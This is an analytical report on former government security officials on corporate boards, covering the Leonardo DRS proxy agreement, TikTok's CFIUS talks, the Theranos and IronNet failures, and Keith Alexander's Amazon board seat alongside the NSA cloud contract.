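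The government vets nominees with a questionnaire, which appears in *Qualifications for Outside Directors/Proxy Holders/Trustees* from the Defense Security Service, the agency that became DCSA. About 256 people a year now complete the form, including the company officials who make the nominations, according to PolicyRisk's *DoD Updates Form to Keep Secrets Safe from Foreign Snoops* (2026). The group of people who do this work is therefore small.

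Every arrangement above a board resolution requires a permanent board committee, the government security committee. Its members are the outside directors or proxy holders and any company officers on the board who hold clearances. The owner's representatives cannot serve on it. The committee must make sure that the company follows security rules, investigates violations and reports them to the government. Its chair must also approve the appointment or replacement of the facility security officer, the employee who runs security day to day, a power that few ordinary boards give a director over a middle-ranking job.

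DCSA can also require written plans for visits, shared services, office locations and the separation of computer networks. It meets the committee at least once a year. The committee's chair sends DCSA an annual report that must describe every breach of the agreement, including accidental ones, and any change in key managers or ownership.

### Leonardo DRS and its proxy holders

Leonardo DRS, based in Arlington, Virginia, makes sensors, electronic warfare equipment and power systems, and has about 7,300 employees. The Italian defence group Leonardo owns 71.3 per cent of it, and the Italian state holds about 30 per cent of the votes in Leonardo. The other DRS shares trade on Nasdaq, so the company has to disclose a good deal. Its *Form 8-K* (2025) includes the full text of its proxy agreement, and its *Schedule 14A* (2026) gives the directors' careers and pay.

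| Proxy holder | Main security or government post | Director since |
|---|---|---|
| Frances Townsend, board chair | White House adviser on homeland security and counter-terrorism, 2004–2008 | 2009 |
| Kenneth Krieg | Under secretary of defence for acquisition, 2005–2007 | 2009 |
| General George Casey | Army chief of staff, 2007–2011 | 2020 |
| Louis Brothers | Under secretary for science and technology at Homeland Security, 2014–2017 | 2023 |
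| Reuben Jeffery | National Security Council staff, then under secretary for economic affairs | 2026 |

David Carey, a former executive director of the CIA, left the board in March 2026, and Jeffery joined the next day. Carey was the only recent proxy holder who had spent most of his career in intelligence. William Lynn, a former deputy secretary of defence, was both chief executive and chairman until the end of 2025. Because Lynn was not a proxy holder, the agreement required a lead director who was one, and Townsend filled that role.

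Leonardo's American holding company chooses the proxy holders after consulting its parent, but DCSA must approve each appointment before it takes effect. Since 2025 the holding company has been able to reappoint a serving proxy holder without asking DCSA again. The proxy holders must make up at least half of the board. They nominate the other four directors, who are the chief executive and three people from a list the holding company proposes. They then vote the holding company's shares to elect all nine directors.

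DRS pays its proxy holders, and the holding company approves their pay but cannot reduce it while they serve. In 2025 each received between $270,000 and $330,000 in cash and shares. Directors who were not proxy holders received the same basic fee, so the written duty brought no extra pay. The company also expects every outside director to own DRS shares worth five times the annual cash fee, or $550,000, within about five years. The regulation calls for "completely disinterested" people, but DRS's proxy holders come to have a substantial interest in its share price.

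The owner can dismiss a proxy holder without DCSA's approval only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and must notify DCSA at least 20 days beforehand. With DCSA's approval, it can also dismiss a proxy holder for breaking the agreement, for example by failing to protect the owner's legitimate economic interests.

### When owner and government disagree

The agreement requires proxy holders to act in what they believe to be the US national interest. They must also serve the company and its shareholder, but only "where not inconsistent with the U.S. national interest". A director's usual duties under state company law apply only as far as the agreement does not override them. The public investors who own the other 28.7 per cent of DRS therefore hold shares in a company where half the board must put the national interest before the company's.

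If Leonardo wanted DRS to move its email onto the group's servers in Italy to save money, DCSA would have to approve the change in advance. If the proxy holders thought Leonardo was pressing for the move to gain influence, they would have to report that to DCSA immediately, and Leonardo could not dismiss them for refusing. Ordinary business meetings between DRS and Leonardo staff also need a proxy holder's prior approval, and employees who meet socially have to file a report afterwards.

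However, the proxy holders need Leonardo's written consent for a merger, borrowing beyond an agreed limit, or buying or selling a business worth more than 2 per cent of annual revenue. If they vote for such a deal without that consent, the vote is void, even if they believe the deal would strengthen national defence.

The duty is hardest to apply when no secret is at risk. If DRS had an unprofitable production line that the Army wanted to keep, closing it would help the shareholders without exposing any classified information. Under an older DCSA page, *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities*, such directors were to act in the company's best interests, consistent with national security concerns, which seems to let them close the line. The agreement puts the national interest first, so a cautious proxy holder might conclude that the line had to stay open. Serving the national interest is much broader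 than protecting secrets, and the agreement leaves the proxy holders to judge where a decision falls between the two.

### The security directors proposed for TikTok

TikTok held no classified contracts, so the FOCI rule did not apply to it. Its Chinese owner, ByteDance, dealt instead with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-led group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. CFIUS can attach conditions to its approval of a deal, such as a new board of directors and an oversight board that reports to the committee (BNN Bloomberg, 2022).

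The two sides negotiated from January 2021 to August 2022. In July 2022 TikTok created a subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, to handle the work most likely to alarm the government, including access to Americans' data and decisions on content moderation. Lawfare describes plans for an independent board to govern it. According to the Sun Journal, the draft agreement would have let federal authorities shape an American board with the power to examine data flows and moderation decisions. Fortune (2024) reports that the 90-page draft included a "kill switch" that would have let CFIUS suspend the platform if TikTok broke the terms.

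Ama Adams, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray (2023), regarded inspections and an outside monitor as fairly typical of such agreements. She was more struck by the plan for a structure "that has allegiance to the United States", and said she had never seen such language to that extent. It would have been more familiar to defence contractors, since proxy holders at DRS accept much the same kind of duty. At a social media company, however, if officials could change what the app recommended, they could influence what Americans saw, and TikTok lobbied for limits on that power, according to Tubefilter's *A leaked draft of TikTok’s U.S. government agreement shows unprecedented federal oversight* (2023).

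TikTok submitted the draft in August 2022. By TikTok's account, CFIUS then stopped substantive negotiations, although two people familiar with the talks told reporters that officials had said a final agreement was close. According to a Politico report that the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2022) cited in a letter, the Defense Department, the Justice Department and the intelligence community wanted to force a sale, while the Treasury was open to the draft. Most security directors come from agencies that, according to that report, preferred a sale to relying on such directors.

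According to TikTok's account in the Dayton Daily News, a Treasury official later told the company that senior officials considered the draft insufficient and that any solution required a sale and the removal of the source code from China. In 2024 Congress passed a law banning the app unless ByteDance sold the American business. When TikTok challenged the law, the Justice Department told the court that the draft would still have let some American data reach China and left ByteDance's executives with influence over the American business. It also argued that the government could not realistically check about two billion lines of code, and so would have had to trust ByteDance to comply.

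That last argument explains why a remedy the Pentagon accepts for DRS seemed too weak for TikTok. The Pentagon is DRS's customer and regards Italy as an ally. It can inspect the work, cancel contracts, or bar the company from new ones. The proposed TikTok directors would have supervised software that engineers in China wrote and updated, and would have learned about it largely from the company they were supposed to watch.

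In January 2026 ByteDance moved TikTok's American business into a joint venture. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, a fund backed by Abu Dhabi, each took 15 per cent, and ByteDance kept just under 20 per cent. The venture announced a seven-member board with an American majority, made up mostly of people from the investing firms and including TikTok's chief executive. The announcement described no directors with a written duty to the government. The government had first considered leaving ByteDance as the owner and binding the directors to such a duty, but it settled for a change of owner. Oracle became responsible for securing American data, a role it also had in the 2022 plan.

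### Whether such directors work

Good evidence is scarce. In 2005 GAO examined the agency that preceded DCSA and found that it did not centrally collect the information it needed to judge its oversight of foreign-influenced contractors, and did not know how many were operating under each kind of arrangement. By 2022 DCSA could at least give the total number of agreements, but that total does not show whether they work. Much of the routine information also comes from the people being supervised, because the committee's chair helps write the annual compliance report.

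The best evidence that the directors restrain owners comes from lawyers who advise owners. In *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era*, Brower and Capito (2025) warn foreign investors that they may be unable to fix a badly run subsidiary. An owner who tries to replace a poor director may face a complaint to the government that it is seeking improper control, and the complaint will be damaging even if it is false. Brower and Capito have reason to stress the drawbacks because they advise such investors, and they name no company that has faced such a complaint. Still, investors would be unlikely to pay for this advice if the agreements were a formality.

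Directors' pay is a minor cost. The five proxy holders at DRS together earned about $1.45 million in 2025, when the company booked $4.2 billion in orders, and a listed company would have to pay some outside directors anyway. The restrictions on working with the parent probably cost more. DRS sold only $29 million of goods and services to the rest of the Leonardo group in 2025 and bought $7 million from it. Trade may be low partly because the companies have different customers, but Brower and Capito argue that limits on cooperation can undermine an investor's reason for buying the company.

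Critics worry that these directors will become too close to either the owner or the government, and the terms at DRS give some support to both concerns. The owner chooses the directors and can reappoint them without a new government review, and Townsend and Krieg have served for 17 years. But directors need government clearances to keep their seats. Krieg also serves on other FOCI boards, and someone who makes a career of such appointments has a reason to stay on good terms with DCSA.

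Brower and Capito warn of a danger that gets less attention: directors may side with the subsidiary's managers. They urge owners to tell directors not to assume that whatever is good for the subsidiary is good for national security. Managers may oppose job cuts or the closure of a production line even when these would not harm the country. This seems the most likely of the three failures, because the directors see the managers every quarter and depend on them for information, while the owner is at arm's length and DCSA may visit once a year.

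### What the written duty makes visible

An investor can look up what a proxy holder at DRS must do if Rome and Washington disagree, but any loyalty that a retired general on the board of an American-owned company still feels to the old service is a private matter. The general may feel none, or may quietly treat a call from a former colleague as an order, and the other directors would have no document to check.

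The DRS agreement also puts in writing several things that ordinary boards leave to custom. It sets out who can dismiss the director and on what grounds, protects the director's pay from retaliation, and requires a record of contacts with the foreign parent, whose influence is the concern. An American-owned company could adopt similar terms voluntarily. For example, it could ask a former official to log approaches from government about the company's business, which would be an easy way to find out how often they happen.

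The existing agreements would be a poor model in one respect, because they protect the company from its owner but not from the government. The Pentagon can impose any further safeguard it considers necessary to keep classified and export-controlled information from the owner, and it can revoke the company's access to secrets. A proxy holder who believed the Pentagon was asking for something harmful could cite a written duty to the national interest, but would be arguing about what that duty means with the department that approved the appointment.

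## Theranos and IronNet: security officials on the boards of companies that failed

Former officials on an ordinary company's board answer only to its shareholders, whereas the proxy holders at Leonardo DRS answer to a government agency that meets with them at least once a year. In a young company, the founder may control most of the shareholder votes. Theranos, which sold blood tests, and IronNet, which sold cybersecurity software, both had distinguished former officials on their boards and a founder who chaired the board. Investors valued both companies for technology that outsiders could not easily inspect, as they now value AI developers. Theranos turned out to be a fraud. IronNet went bankrupt two years after it went public, and its investors also alleged fraud but settled before any court ruled on the claim.

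### The Theranos board

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, when she was 19, and left Stanford University to run it. She said that its portable analyser could perform a comprehensive range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Investors put in more than $700 million, and by 2014 their investments valued the company at $9 billion. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, the analyser could complete only a small number of tests. Theranos ran the vast majority on other manufacturers' machines, some of which it had modified.

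George Shultz, secretary of state under President Reagan, joined the Theranos board in 2011 and introduced most of the outside directors who came after him. They included Henry Kissinger, another former secretary of state, and William Perry, a former secretary of defence. Sam Nunn had chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, Admiral Gary Roughead had led the Navy, and General James Mattis had commanded American forces in the Middle East. None of the six was an intelligence veteran in the strict sense. None had a medical background either, although another director, the former senator Bill Frist, had been a heart surgeon.

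The SEC's (2018) complaint against Holmes describes her as both chief executive and chairman of the board. She also controlled most of the shareholder votes, so she could replace directors who opposed her, and would probably have done so if they had tried to dismiss her.

### What Mattis did for the company

Mattis met Holmes in 2011, while he was still in command. He came to the company through Shultz, according to Courthouse News. A small machine that could test a wounded soldier's blood near the front would have been very useful to him, and he wanted a pilot project to speed up its adoption by the armed forces, according to his later testimony, reported in KTVU's *Former Secretary of Defense James Mattis testifies in Theranos trial*.

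In 2012 a regulatory expert at the Defense Department contacted the Food and Drug Administration about Theranos. Holmes asked Mattis to help get the information "corrected". Fortune (2016) reports that he forwarded the exchange to military officials the same day, calling the matter fairly straightforward and complaining that "we're a year into this and not yet deployed".

In Mattis's defense, he was asking for a trial, and an honest trial might have exposed the machine's limits years before journalists did. But the expert had asked whether the company was complying with the rules, and Mattis treated the question as a delay in his message. The military's own checks still worked. Its regulatory officials had flagged problems with Theranos's approach, according to the Press Herald, and the armed forces never used the device on a battlefield, only in a study of burns.

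In March 2013, shortly before he retired, Mattis emailed Holmes that he was a "strong believer" in what she had built and hoped to test it soon in a war zone. By July he was asking for clearance to join her board and expected the military to become a customer, though "likely not immediately, or in a big way". Court TV's *Former US defense secretary testifies in Holmes fraud trial* quotes both emails. American law did not stop a general from joining the board of a company whose product he had promoted while serving. Mattis joined the board that July and invested $85,000 of his own money, according to KEYT's *Former Defense Secretary James Mattis invested $85,000 in Theranos*.

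The SEC alleged that Holmes told investors the armed forces were using Theranos's device on the battlefield in Afghanistan and on medical evacuation helicopters. Mattis was better placed than almost anyone to know that this was false. He testified that, to his knowledge, the military had never deployed it (MassDevice, *Former defense chief James Mattis testifies in Elizabeth Holmes federal fraud trial*). But he could have caught the lie only if he had seen what Holmes was telling investors, and directors don't usually check a founder's sales pitch in detail.

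### What the directors learned, and when

At least one director heard a warning early. Shultz's grandson Tyler worked at Theranos, resigned in 2014 and took his concerns about the tests to his grandfather, who sided with Holmes. Tyler then became a source for John Carreyrou, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter whose first article about the company's problems appeared in October 2015.

According to Dark Daily, Mattis testified that he and other directors were surprised to learn in 2015 that Theranos was using its competitors' equipment. He had been a director for two years by then. He told the jury that he eventually "didn't know what to believe" about the company.

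Later that October Theranos announced that it had cut its board from 12 members to five. Shultz, Kissinger, Perry, Nunn and Roughead moved to a nonvoting "board of counselors". The five directors were Holmes, her deputy Ramesh Balwani, the company's lawyer David Boies, the construction executive Riley Bechtel, and Mattis. The change removed several famous men who had no expertise in blood testing, but it left three people who worked for the company with a majority of the votes. Theranos did not announce a panel of laboratory specialists until April 2016, and they were advisers without a vote.

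In 2016 federal regulators barred Holmes from running a medical laboratory, but she remained chief executive. Mattis was still on the board that December, when Donald Trump chose him as secretary of defence, and he left to take the post. Pavićević and Keil found that boards with military directors at large manufacturers tended to dismiss failing chief executives, but that this tendency was weaker where the chief executive also chaired the board, as Holmes did.

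Theranos dissolved in September 2018. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of wire fraud and conspiracy, and the judge sentenced her to just over 11 years in prison. The SEC's complaints charged Theranos, Holmes and Balwani but none of the outside directors.

### IronNet's listing and its forecasts

Keith Alexander ran the NSA for more than eight years, retired in 2014, and founded IronNet the same year. Its software looked for signs of intrusion on a customer's network and let customers share warnings with each other. By 2018 the company had raised $78 million in an investment round. Kleiner Perkins' *IronNet, Founded by Ex-Pentagon Brass, Raises $78 Million Series B* presents the investment as a bet on Alexander's government experience.

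Several IronNet directors knew the field as well as Alexander did. Mike McConnell had been director of the NSA and later of national intelligence. Jack Keane had been the Army's second most senior general. Mike Rogers had chaired the House Intelligence Committee (he is not the admiral of the same name who succeeded Alexander at the NSA). The database LittleSis also lists Jan Tighe, a former director of naval intelligence.

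IronNet joined the New York Stock Exchange on 27 August 2021 without the usual public offering, by merging with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a listed shell that raises money first and then looks for a private business to buy. *In re IronNet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2023), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, sets out the forecasts IronNet gave investors for the financial year ending on 31 January 2022. Annual recurring revenue is the amount a company's existing contracts would bring in over a year if every customer renewed.

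| When IronNet gave the forecast | Revenue | Annual recurring revenue |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $54.2 million | $68 million |
| 10 August 2021 | $43–45 million | $75 million |
| 14 September 2021 | $43–45 million | $75 million |
| 15 December 2021 | $26 million | $30 million |

At the end of July 2021, IronNet's annual recurring revenue was $24.1 million. To reach $75 million, it had to add about $51 million in six months, more than twice its existing total. Its quarterly revenue had fallen to $6.1 million from $7.9 million a year earlier.

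On 15 September, the day after IronNet repeated its forecast, its share price rose from $23.32 to $32.12, so fast that the exchange briefly halted trading. The Intercept's *Former NSA Chief Keith Alexander Accused of Pump-and-Dump Investment Scheme* (2022) describes excitement on Reddit about a former NSA chief who promised such growth. The company's market value passed $3 billion.

In December IronNet removed from its forecast every large deal it had not yet signed. It said most were with the US public sector and blamed delays in federal funding. The shares fell 31 per cent in a day, to $6.80, and by the following September were trading slightly above $2.

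### Alexander's share sales and the lawsuit

Alexander received about 11.4 million shares in the merger. He and other insiders had agreed not to sell for 180 days, but an exception let him sell 5 per cent of his holding. On 17 September he set up a plan to sell shares automatically whenever the price reached certain levels. In October and November he sold 477,625 shares under the plan for $5.1 million.

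He sold about 4 per cent of the stock he owned. The Intercept reported that he had sold over 85 per cent, but that percentage counts only the shares he was free to sell. The average price works out at roughly $10.70, about a third of what the shares had reached on 15 September but well above the December price. He still held the other 96 per cent when the price collapsed, which makes it less plausible that he deliberately planned to inflate the shares and get out. He could still have known that the forecast was weak when he sold.

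Investors sued in April 2022, arguing that IronNet's forecast depended on defence money that Congress usually authorises only in December. The money then takes months to reach individual contracts, and IronNet's financial year ended in January. The company replied that funds from the previous year's law were still available, that many of the deals did not need new defence money, and that it had warned investors that government sales were unpredictable.

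In August 2023 the judge refused to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge must accept the investors' factual allegations as true and ask whether they suggest deliberate deception at least as strongly as an innocent explanation. The judge thought they did. IronNet had issued general warnings about budget delays when a specific delay was already near, which the judge compared to warning a hiker about a ditch when the Grand Canyon lies ahead. The judge rejected part of the claim, finding that vague talk of "momentum" with customers was ordinary corporate optimism.

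Alexander's government experience counted against him in the lawsuit. The investors alleged that someone with his "knowledge of the inner workings of the government" must have understood that the money would not arrive in time, and the judge accepted that the allegation supported their case. A founder from another industry could more easily have claimed not to understand the federal budget.

IronNet settled the case before trial for $6.6 million, about 15 per cent of the investors' estimated losses of $44.4 million, according to Novinson (2024), in *IronNet Settles Securities Fraud Class Action Suit for $6.6M*. Up to $3.2 million of that could go to legal fees and other costs, according to ClaimDepot's *IronNet $6.63M Securities Class Action Settlement*. If the full amount were deducted, investors would recover about eight cents for each dollar of estimated losses.

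### Bankruptcy and the AP investigation

In July 2023 IronNet agreed to a plan to go private with C5 Capital, which had led its 2018 investment round, and another investor. Linda Zecher, the chairman of C5, replaced Alexander as chief executive, according to Help Net Security's *IronNet appoints Linda Zecher as CEO*, and Alexander stayed on as non-executive chairman. IronNet had raised more than $400 million under Alexander, SecurityWeek reports, but it ran out of money before the plan could rescue it. In September 2023 it sent almost all its staff home without pay, and on 29 September it dismissed its 104 employees and stopped operating.

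ABI's *Cybersecurity Company Founded by Ex-NSA Director Files for Bankruptcy* reports that IronNet first planned to liquidate but instead filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a business reorganise its debts. A Delaware court approved the reorganisation on 18 January 2024. IronNet emerged as a private company with about $37.7 million less debt, and Alexander left the board. The company stayed in business and in January 2025 announced a new chief executive, the retired admiral Mike Hewitt (IronNet, 2025). Accounts of the bankruptcy, including *IronNet Has Shut Down* (Schneier, 2024), often say mistakenly that the company closed for good.

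In October 2024, the news agency AP published an investigation of IronNet's collapse. Former employees, national security experts and analysts blamed questionable business practices and poor products. They also mentioned associations that might have exposed the firm to Kremlin interference, though this is not evidence that any interference took place. Mark Berly, a former vice president, said the company's leaders had created a culture of deceit "just like Theranos".

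*The Grifting Continues* (2024), a blog post, quotes a part of the investigation in which other former employees gave a less dramatic account. They said IronNet hired capable engineers whose products showed promise, but executives did not spend the time or money to finish them. Former employees of a bankrupt company have reasons to blame its managers, and Alexander did not respond to AP's questions. Still, the falling revenue and cancelled forecasts are consistent with their account.

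### What the famous names did for investors

Investors in a young company usually can't test the product themselves, so they look for signs that someone competent has. A former secretary of defence on the board looks like such a sign, because investors may assume that he would not risk his reputation without checking. Theranos's directors seem to have made a similar assumption about each other.

Shultz's role as recruiter made this much worse. Suppose each director had an 80 per cent chance of noticing that the analyser did not work. If six directors checked independently, all six would miss the problem about once in 15,600 cases (0.2⁶). But if five of them relied on Shultz, the board would miss it 20 per cent of the time, the same as Shultz alone. Investors saw six eminent names and had no easy way to know how many of them had judged for themselves.

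The evidence that these officials' names persuaded investors to invest is good but indirect. The SEC said that the false claims about military use mattered because they "lent legitimacy" to Theranos, but it was describing the company's supposed relationship with the Pentagon, not its directors. IronNet's share price jumped the day after a very optimistic forecast, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the forecast from that of Alexander's name. Richard Stiennon, a cybersecurity industry analyst, told AP that the company's biggest attraction was Alexander's "aura", since its idea of pooling threat data from many clients was not unique.

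This is a particular danger when a company's claims concern security, because describing its defences in detail helps attackers. An AI developer that presents a former intelligence chief as proof that it can protect its models gives outsiders very little they can check. Outsiders would learn more from the results of an independent attempt to break in.

### What the directors could have asked

Theranos's directors did not understand blood testing, which is the usual explanation of what went wrong, but the most useful questions required no medical knowledge. The directors could have asked what share of patients' tests ran on the company's own machine and how much money had come in the previous year. A retired admiral could have understood the answers, provided he got them from someone other than Holmes. Theranos had projected more than $100 million in revenue for 2014 and earned little more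 than $100,000.

Getting that information from someone else would have been awkward, because a director who phones the head of the laboratory without telling the chief executive implies that he doesn't trust her. Mattis seems to have trusted Holmes a good deal. His early emails called her "young Elizabeth", he found her "sharp, articulate, committed", and he recommended his former chief bodyguard to her. He also testified that being impressed by her "didn't take the place for having the device prove itself". He had wanted the military to test the device, but once he joined the board, it had no equivalent test to insist on.

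Ignorance of cybersecurity on the board cannot explain IronNet's failure. McConnell, like Alexander, had run the NSA, and a board with his experience could judge whether the software would detect a serious intruder. But a career in intelligence gives little practice in judging whether banks and power companies would pay for it when Cisco and Palo Alto Networks sold competing products. IronNet might have gained more from a director who had spent twenty years selling business software.

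The optimistic forecast is harder to excuse, because it depended on annual defence budgets, which these directors knew well. Keane had helped run an army funded by them. Anyone with that background could have asked how many of the expected contracts were waiting for Congress and what the forecast would be without them. In December the company removed the unsigned deals, which cut the $75 million forecast by $45 million. If any director raised the issue in September, it did not change the forecast. The board's discussions are private, so it is impossible to say whether the directors deferred to Alexander, shared his optimism or were never shown the list of deals.

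Former officials may be especially prone to this optimism. An agency head who says that a product is needed has usually heard so for years from people who believe it. But the people who want a product often do not control the money, and a legislature, a budget office or a procurement officer who has never met the company's founder can hold up a contract. In the studies described earlier, companies with connected directors won more contracts on average, but IronNet's unusually good connections could not make Congress pass a budget sooner.

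### The companies nobody writes about

Theranos and IronNet are famous because they failed, so they can show how a board of former officials goes wrong but not how often it does. Half of the 12,869 firms in the earlier count had a former executive branch employee in a top post. If such people made no difference, about half of the failures among those firms would still have involved one.

Press coverage makes the problem worse. The collapse of a medium-sized software company is normally a story for the trade press, but a national news agency will cover it if the company was led by a former NSA director. IronNet also listed during a boom in SPAC mergers that led to dozens of scandals and lawsuits, as The Intercept noted. The electric vehicle company Nikola, for example, was founded by an entrepreneur rather than a general, and it paid $125 million to settle charges that it had misled investors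 about its technology. Finding out whether former officials made failure more likely would require comparing SPAC companies that had them on the board with similar ones that did not.

Alexander and Mattis have also served on the boards of companies that did not fail. Alexander joined Amazon's board in 2020, and Mattis joined the board of General Dynamics in 2013, within weeks of joining Theranos's. General Dynamics published audited accounts, and its customer tested its submarines and tanks before accepting them, so its directors were far from the only people checking whether its products worked.

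## Amazon: a former NSA director and a board security committee

Keith Alexander joined Amazon's board while he was running IronNet and stayed for more than two years after IronNet filed for bankruptcy. Amazon did not need his name to persuade anyone that its products worked, because it already had the world's largest cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. Amazon now also trains its own AI models, called Nova. But AWS also sells to the NSA, the agency Alexander had led. His time on the board raises the questions of whether he helped Amazon win work from his old agency and whether a board with such a director protects a company's data better.

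### Committee seats, pay and independence

Amazon (2020) told investors that its board had elected Alexander on 9 September 2020 and placed him on the audit committee, which had four members according to Reuters' *Ex-NSA chief Keith Alexander joins Amazon board* (2020). Alexander is an intelligence veteran in the strict sense, having led both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's force for defending and attacking computer networks, from 2010 to 2014 (West Point AOG, *GEN(R) Alexander ’74 Named to Amazon Board*, 2020).

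Fintool's *Keith Alexander*, a profile on a financial data site, reports that Alexander later chaired the board's security committee and that Amazon valued his expertise in cybersecurity, risk management, public policy and geopolitics. These reasons are sensible, because AWS stores data for banks and governments, which gives foreign intelligence services a strong motive to attack it.

According to Amazon's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2026), the security committee oversees the policies that protect Amazon's systems, the company's compliance with data protection rules, and the board's response to any serious cyberattack. It also hears from the chief security officer. In 2025 it reviewed security spending, internal audit findings, and new regulation.

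The security committee met twice that year, while the audit committee met six times. Directors can talk to the security chief between meetings, so the number of meetings is only a rough guide to how closely they oversee security, but outsiders have little other evidence. Amazon's website lists the charters of its other three committees but not the security committee's. The directors who handle nominations and governance are responsible for AI policy, not the security committee.

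Amazon pays its outside directors only in shares. The shares vest over three years and are meant to be worth about $355,000 a year regardless of committee roles, so Alexander earned nothing extra for chairing a committee. At the end of 2025 he had 2,605 unvested shares, worth roughly $600,000 at the price on that September's grants. Directors forfeit unvested shares when they leave.

The board judged Alexander independent under the rules of Nasdaq, where Amazon's shares are listed. It considered payments that Amazon had made to businesses led by two other directors, and reported no such payments for Alexander. In an earlier year it had considered IronNet's bankruptcy and still found him independent, according to Fintool. A post he had held at one of Amazon's customers six years before he joined the board would not affect that finding. A director described as independent in a company filing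 may therefore still have close ties to a government buyer.

On 7 April 2026 Alexander told Amazon that he would not stand for re-election at the annual meeting on 20 May. The proxy statement gives no reason. He was not among the nominees, and shareholders approved all the company's proposals, according to Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) Proxy Filing summary*, so he no longer serves. The proxy statement already listed Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist and dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as chair of the security committee. Amazon's board still includes a former security official, lead independent director Jamie Gorelick, who was once general counsel of the Defense Department.

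### The WildandStormy contract

In 2019 the NSA began planning to buy cloud services under the code name WildandStormy. The winner would provide computing for the agency's classified and unclassified work, especially its top secret network, for five years with an option for five more. The contract guaranteed $1 million of orders but allowed up to $10 billion.

GAO also hears complaints from companies that lose federal contracts. Most of what the public knows about WildandStormy comes from GAO's ruling on one such complaint, *Microsoft Corporation* (2021). The government removed secret and commercially sensitive passages from the public version.

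| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The NSA starts drafting its requirements |
| 9 September 2020 | Alexander joins Amazon's board |
| 5 November 2020 | The NSA asks for bids |
| 18 December 2020 | Full proposals are due from Amazon and Microsoft, the last two of four bidders |
| July 2021 | The NSA chooses Amazon |
| 21 July 2021 | Microsoft protests |
| 29 October 2021 | GAO upholds part of the protest |
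| April 2022 | The NSA confirms that it has chosen Amazon again |

The award was secret until August 2021, when the news site Nextgov reported it along with Microsoft's protest, according to SiliconANGLE's *NSA awards $10B cloud computing contract to AWS* (2021).

The NSA gave more weight to technical and management quality than to price. Microsoft bid about $422 million for a set of sample orders, and Amazon bid about $482 million. The selecting official decided that Amazon's proposal was good enough to justify the extra $60 million.

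GAO checks whether the agency followed its own published criteria and had reasonable grounds for its conclusions, but does not rescore proposals. It found two errors in the technical scoring, both of which had helped Amazon.

The first concerned how Microsoft would add new services to the top secret network. The NSA's evaluators wrote that, under a Microsoft contract, the Defense Information Systems Agency, the Pentagon's IT provider, had to approve such services. They recorded a significant weakness because another agency could then have delayed the NSA's work. No such contract existed, and the NSA later explained that its evaluators had "assumed" or "guessed" that one did. Microsoft's proposal described a separate process for top secret services that did not involve the other agency.

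The second error was about latency, the time data takes to travel to a data centre and back. Latency includes both the time light needs to cross the cable and the delay that routers and encryption devices add. The NSA assumed that light covers about 124 miles of cable in a millisecond. At that speed, the 100-mile round trip to a data centre 50 miles away takes 0.8 milliseconds. If the equipment adds half a millisecond in each direction, the true latency is 1.8 milliseconds.

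Amazon reported smaller figures that left out the equipment, as it disclosed in a footnote, for data centres it had not yet built. Microsoft's figures included the equipment and were mostly for data centres already in use. The evaluators compared the figures directly and credited Amazon with a significant strength. GAO concluded that the results would have been very similar if both companies had left out the equipment.

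It also questioned the NSA's emphasis on Amazon being 17 per cent cheaper on a set of benchmark tests, because those tests made up only 0.06 per cent of the total price compared. The auditors did not rule on this, because they had already decided that the NSA should choose again.

They rejected most of Microsoft's other complaints, including the most important one. Amazon had offered data centres that would handle only the NSA's classified work. Microsoft's would also have served other intelligence agencies, and its proposal did not explain which agency's work would come first if they all needed capacity at once. The NSA was entitled to prefer Amazon for that reason, and the preference did not depend on either error.

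GAO recommended that the NSA re-evaluate the technical proposals and make a new decision. MeriTalk reported that GAO expressed no view on which proposal was better. In April 2022 the NSA confirmed that it had picked Amazon again, according to Washington Technology's *NSA re-awards secret $10 billion contract to Amazon* (2022). Microsoft did not protest a second time, according to sources cited in GovCon Wire's *NSA Reissues Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Contract Award to AWS* (2022), which suggests it saw little chance of winning. Without a second protest, no outside body published an account of how the NSA had corrected its errors.

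### Whether Alexander had any part in it

There is no public evidence that Alexander advised on Amazon's bid or spoke to the NSA about it, or that he stayed out of it. The public version of the ruling doesn't mention him.

Microsoft did allege a conflict of interest over AWS's hiring of the former chief technology officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images. Microsoft argued that the NSA should have investigated because the two agencies might work together on cloud computing. GAO dismissed the claim because Microsoft had offered no "hard facts". Alexander's link to the NSA was much closer, and Microsoft's lawyers had good reason to raise his board seat if they thought it would help. Their apparent silence is weak evidence that they had found nothing, because the ruling has deletions and does not address every argument Microsoft made.

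The timing also weakens the suspicion. Alexander joined Amazon six years after leaving the NSA, which had by then started drafting its requirements. Amazon already ran a top secret cloud for the CIA, in a facility that NSA and CIA staff had jointly approved, so it would have been a strong bidder without him. The possibility of such coincidences makes contract statistics hard to interpret.

It also means little that both errors favoured Amazon, because Microsoft brought the protest and had no reason to point out mistakes in its own favour. One would expect almost any successful protest to identify errors that helped the winner.

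His financial interest in the contract was also small, because it could hardly have changed the value of his Amazon shares. Even if the NSA spent the full $10 billion over ten years, that would average $1 billion a year, and Amazon's sales in 2021 were about $470 billion.

Even so, the appearance of a conflict is hard to remove, because outsiders cannot read the files that would settle the matter. By 2020 all of Alexander's cooling-off periods had ended. The lifetime ban on lobbying over his own past work did not apply to a contract that the agency began planning five years after he left. He could lawfully have telephoned former colleagues to recommend Amazon, and the rules on former officials did not require either side to record the call. It would have been illegal for anyone at the agency to give him Microsoft's bid, but a general recommendation would not have involved secret information.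 The public record would therefore look the same whether or not he made such a call.

Amazon could clear up much of this by stating whether, and from what date, Alexander had recused himself from any discussion of the bid, and whether he had contacted NSA staff about the company's business. The NSA could disclose whether the evaluators, or the official who chose the winner, had worked closely with him or heard from him during the competition. Its inspector general, who can read classified files, could check both accounts and publish the conclusion without revealing anything about the bids.

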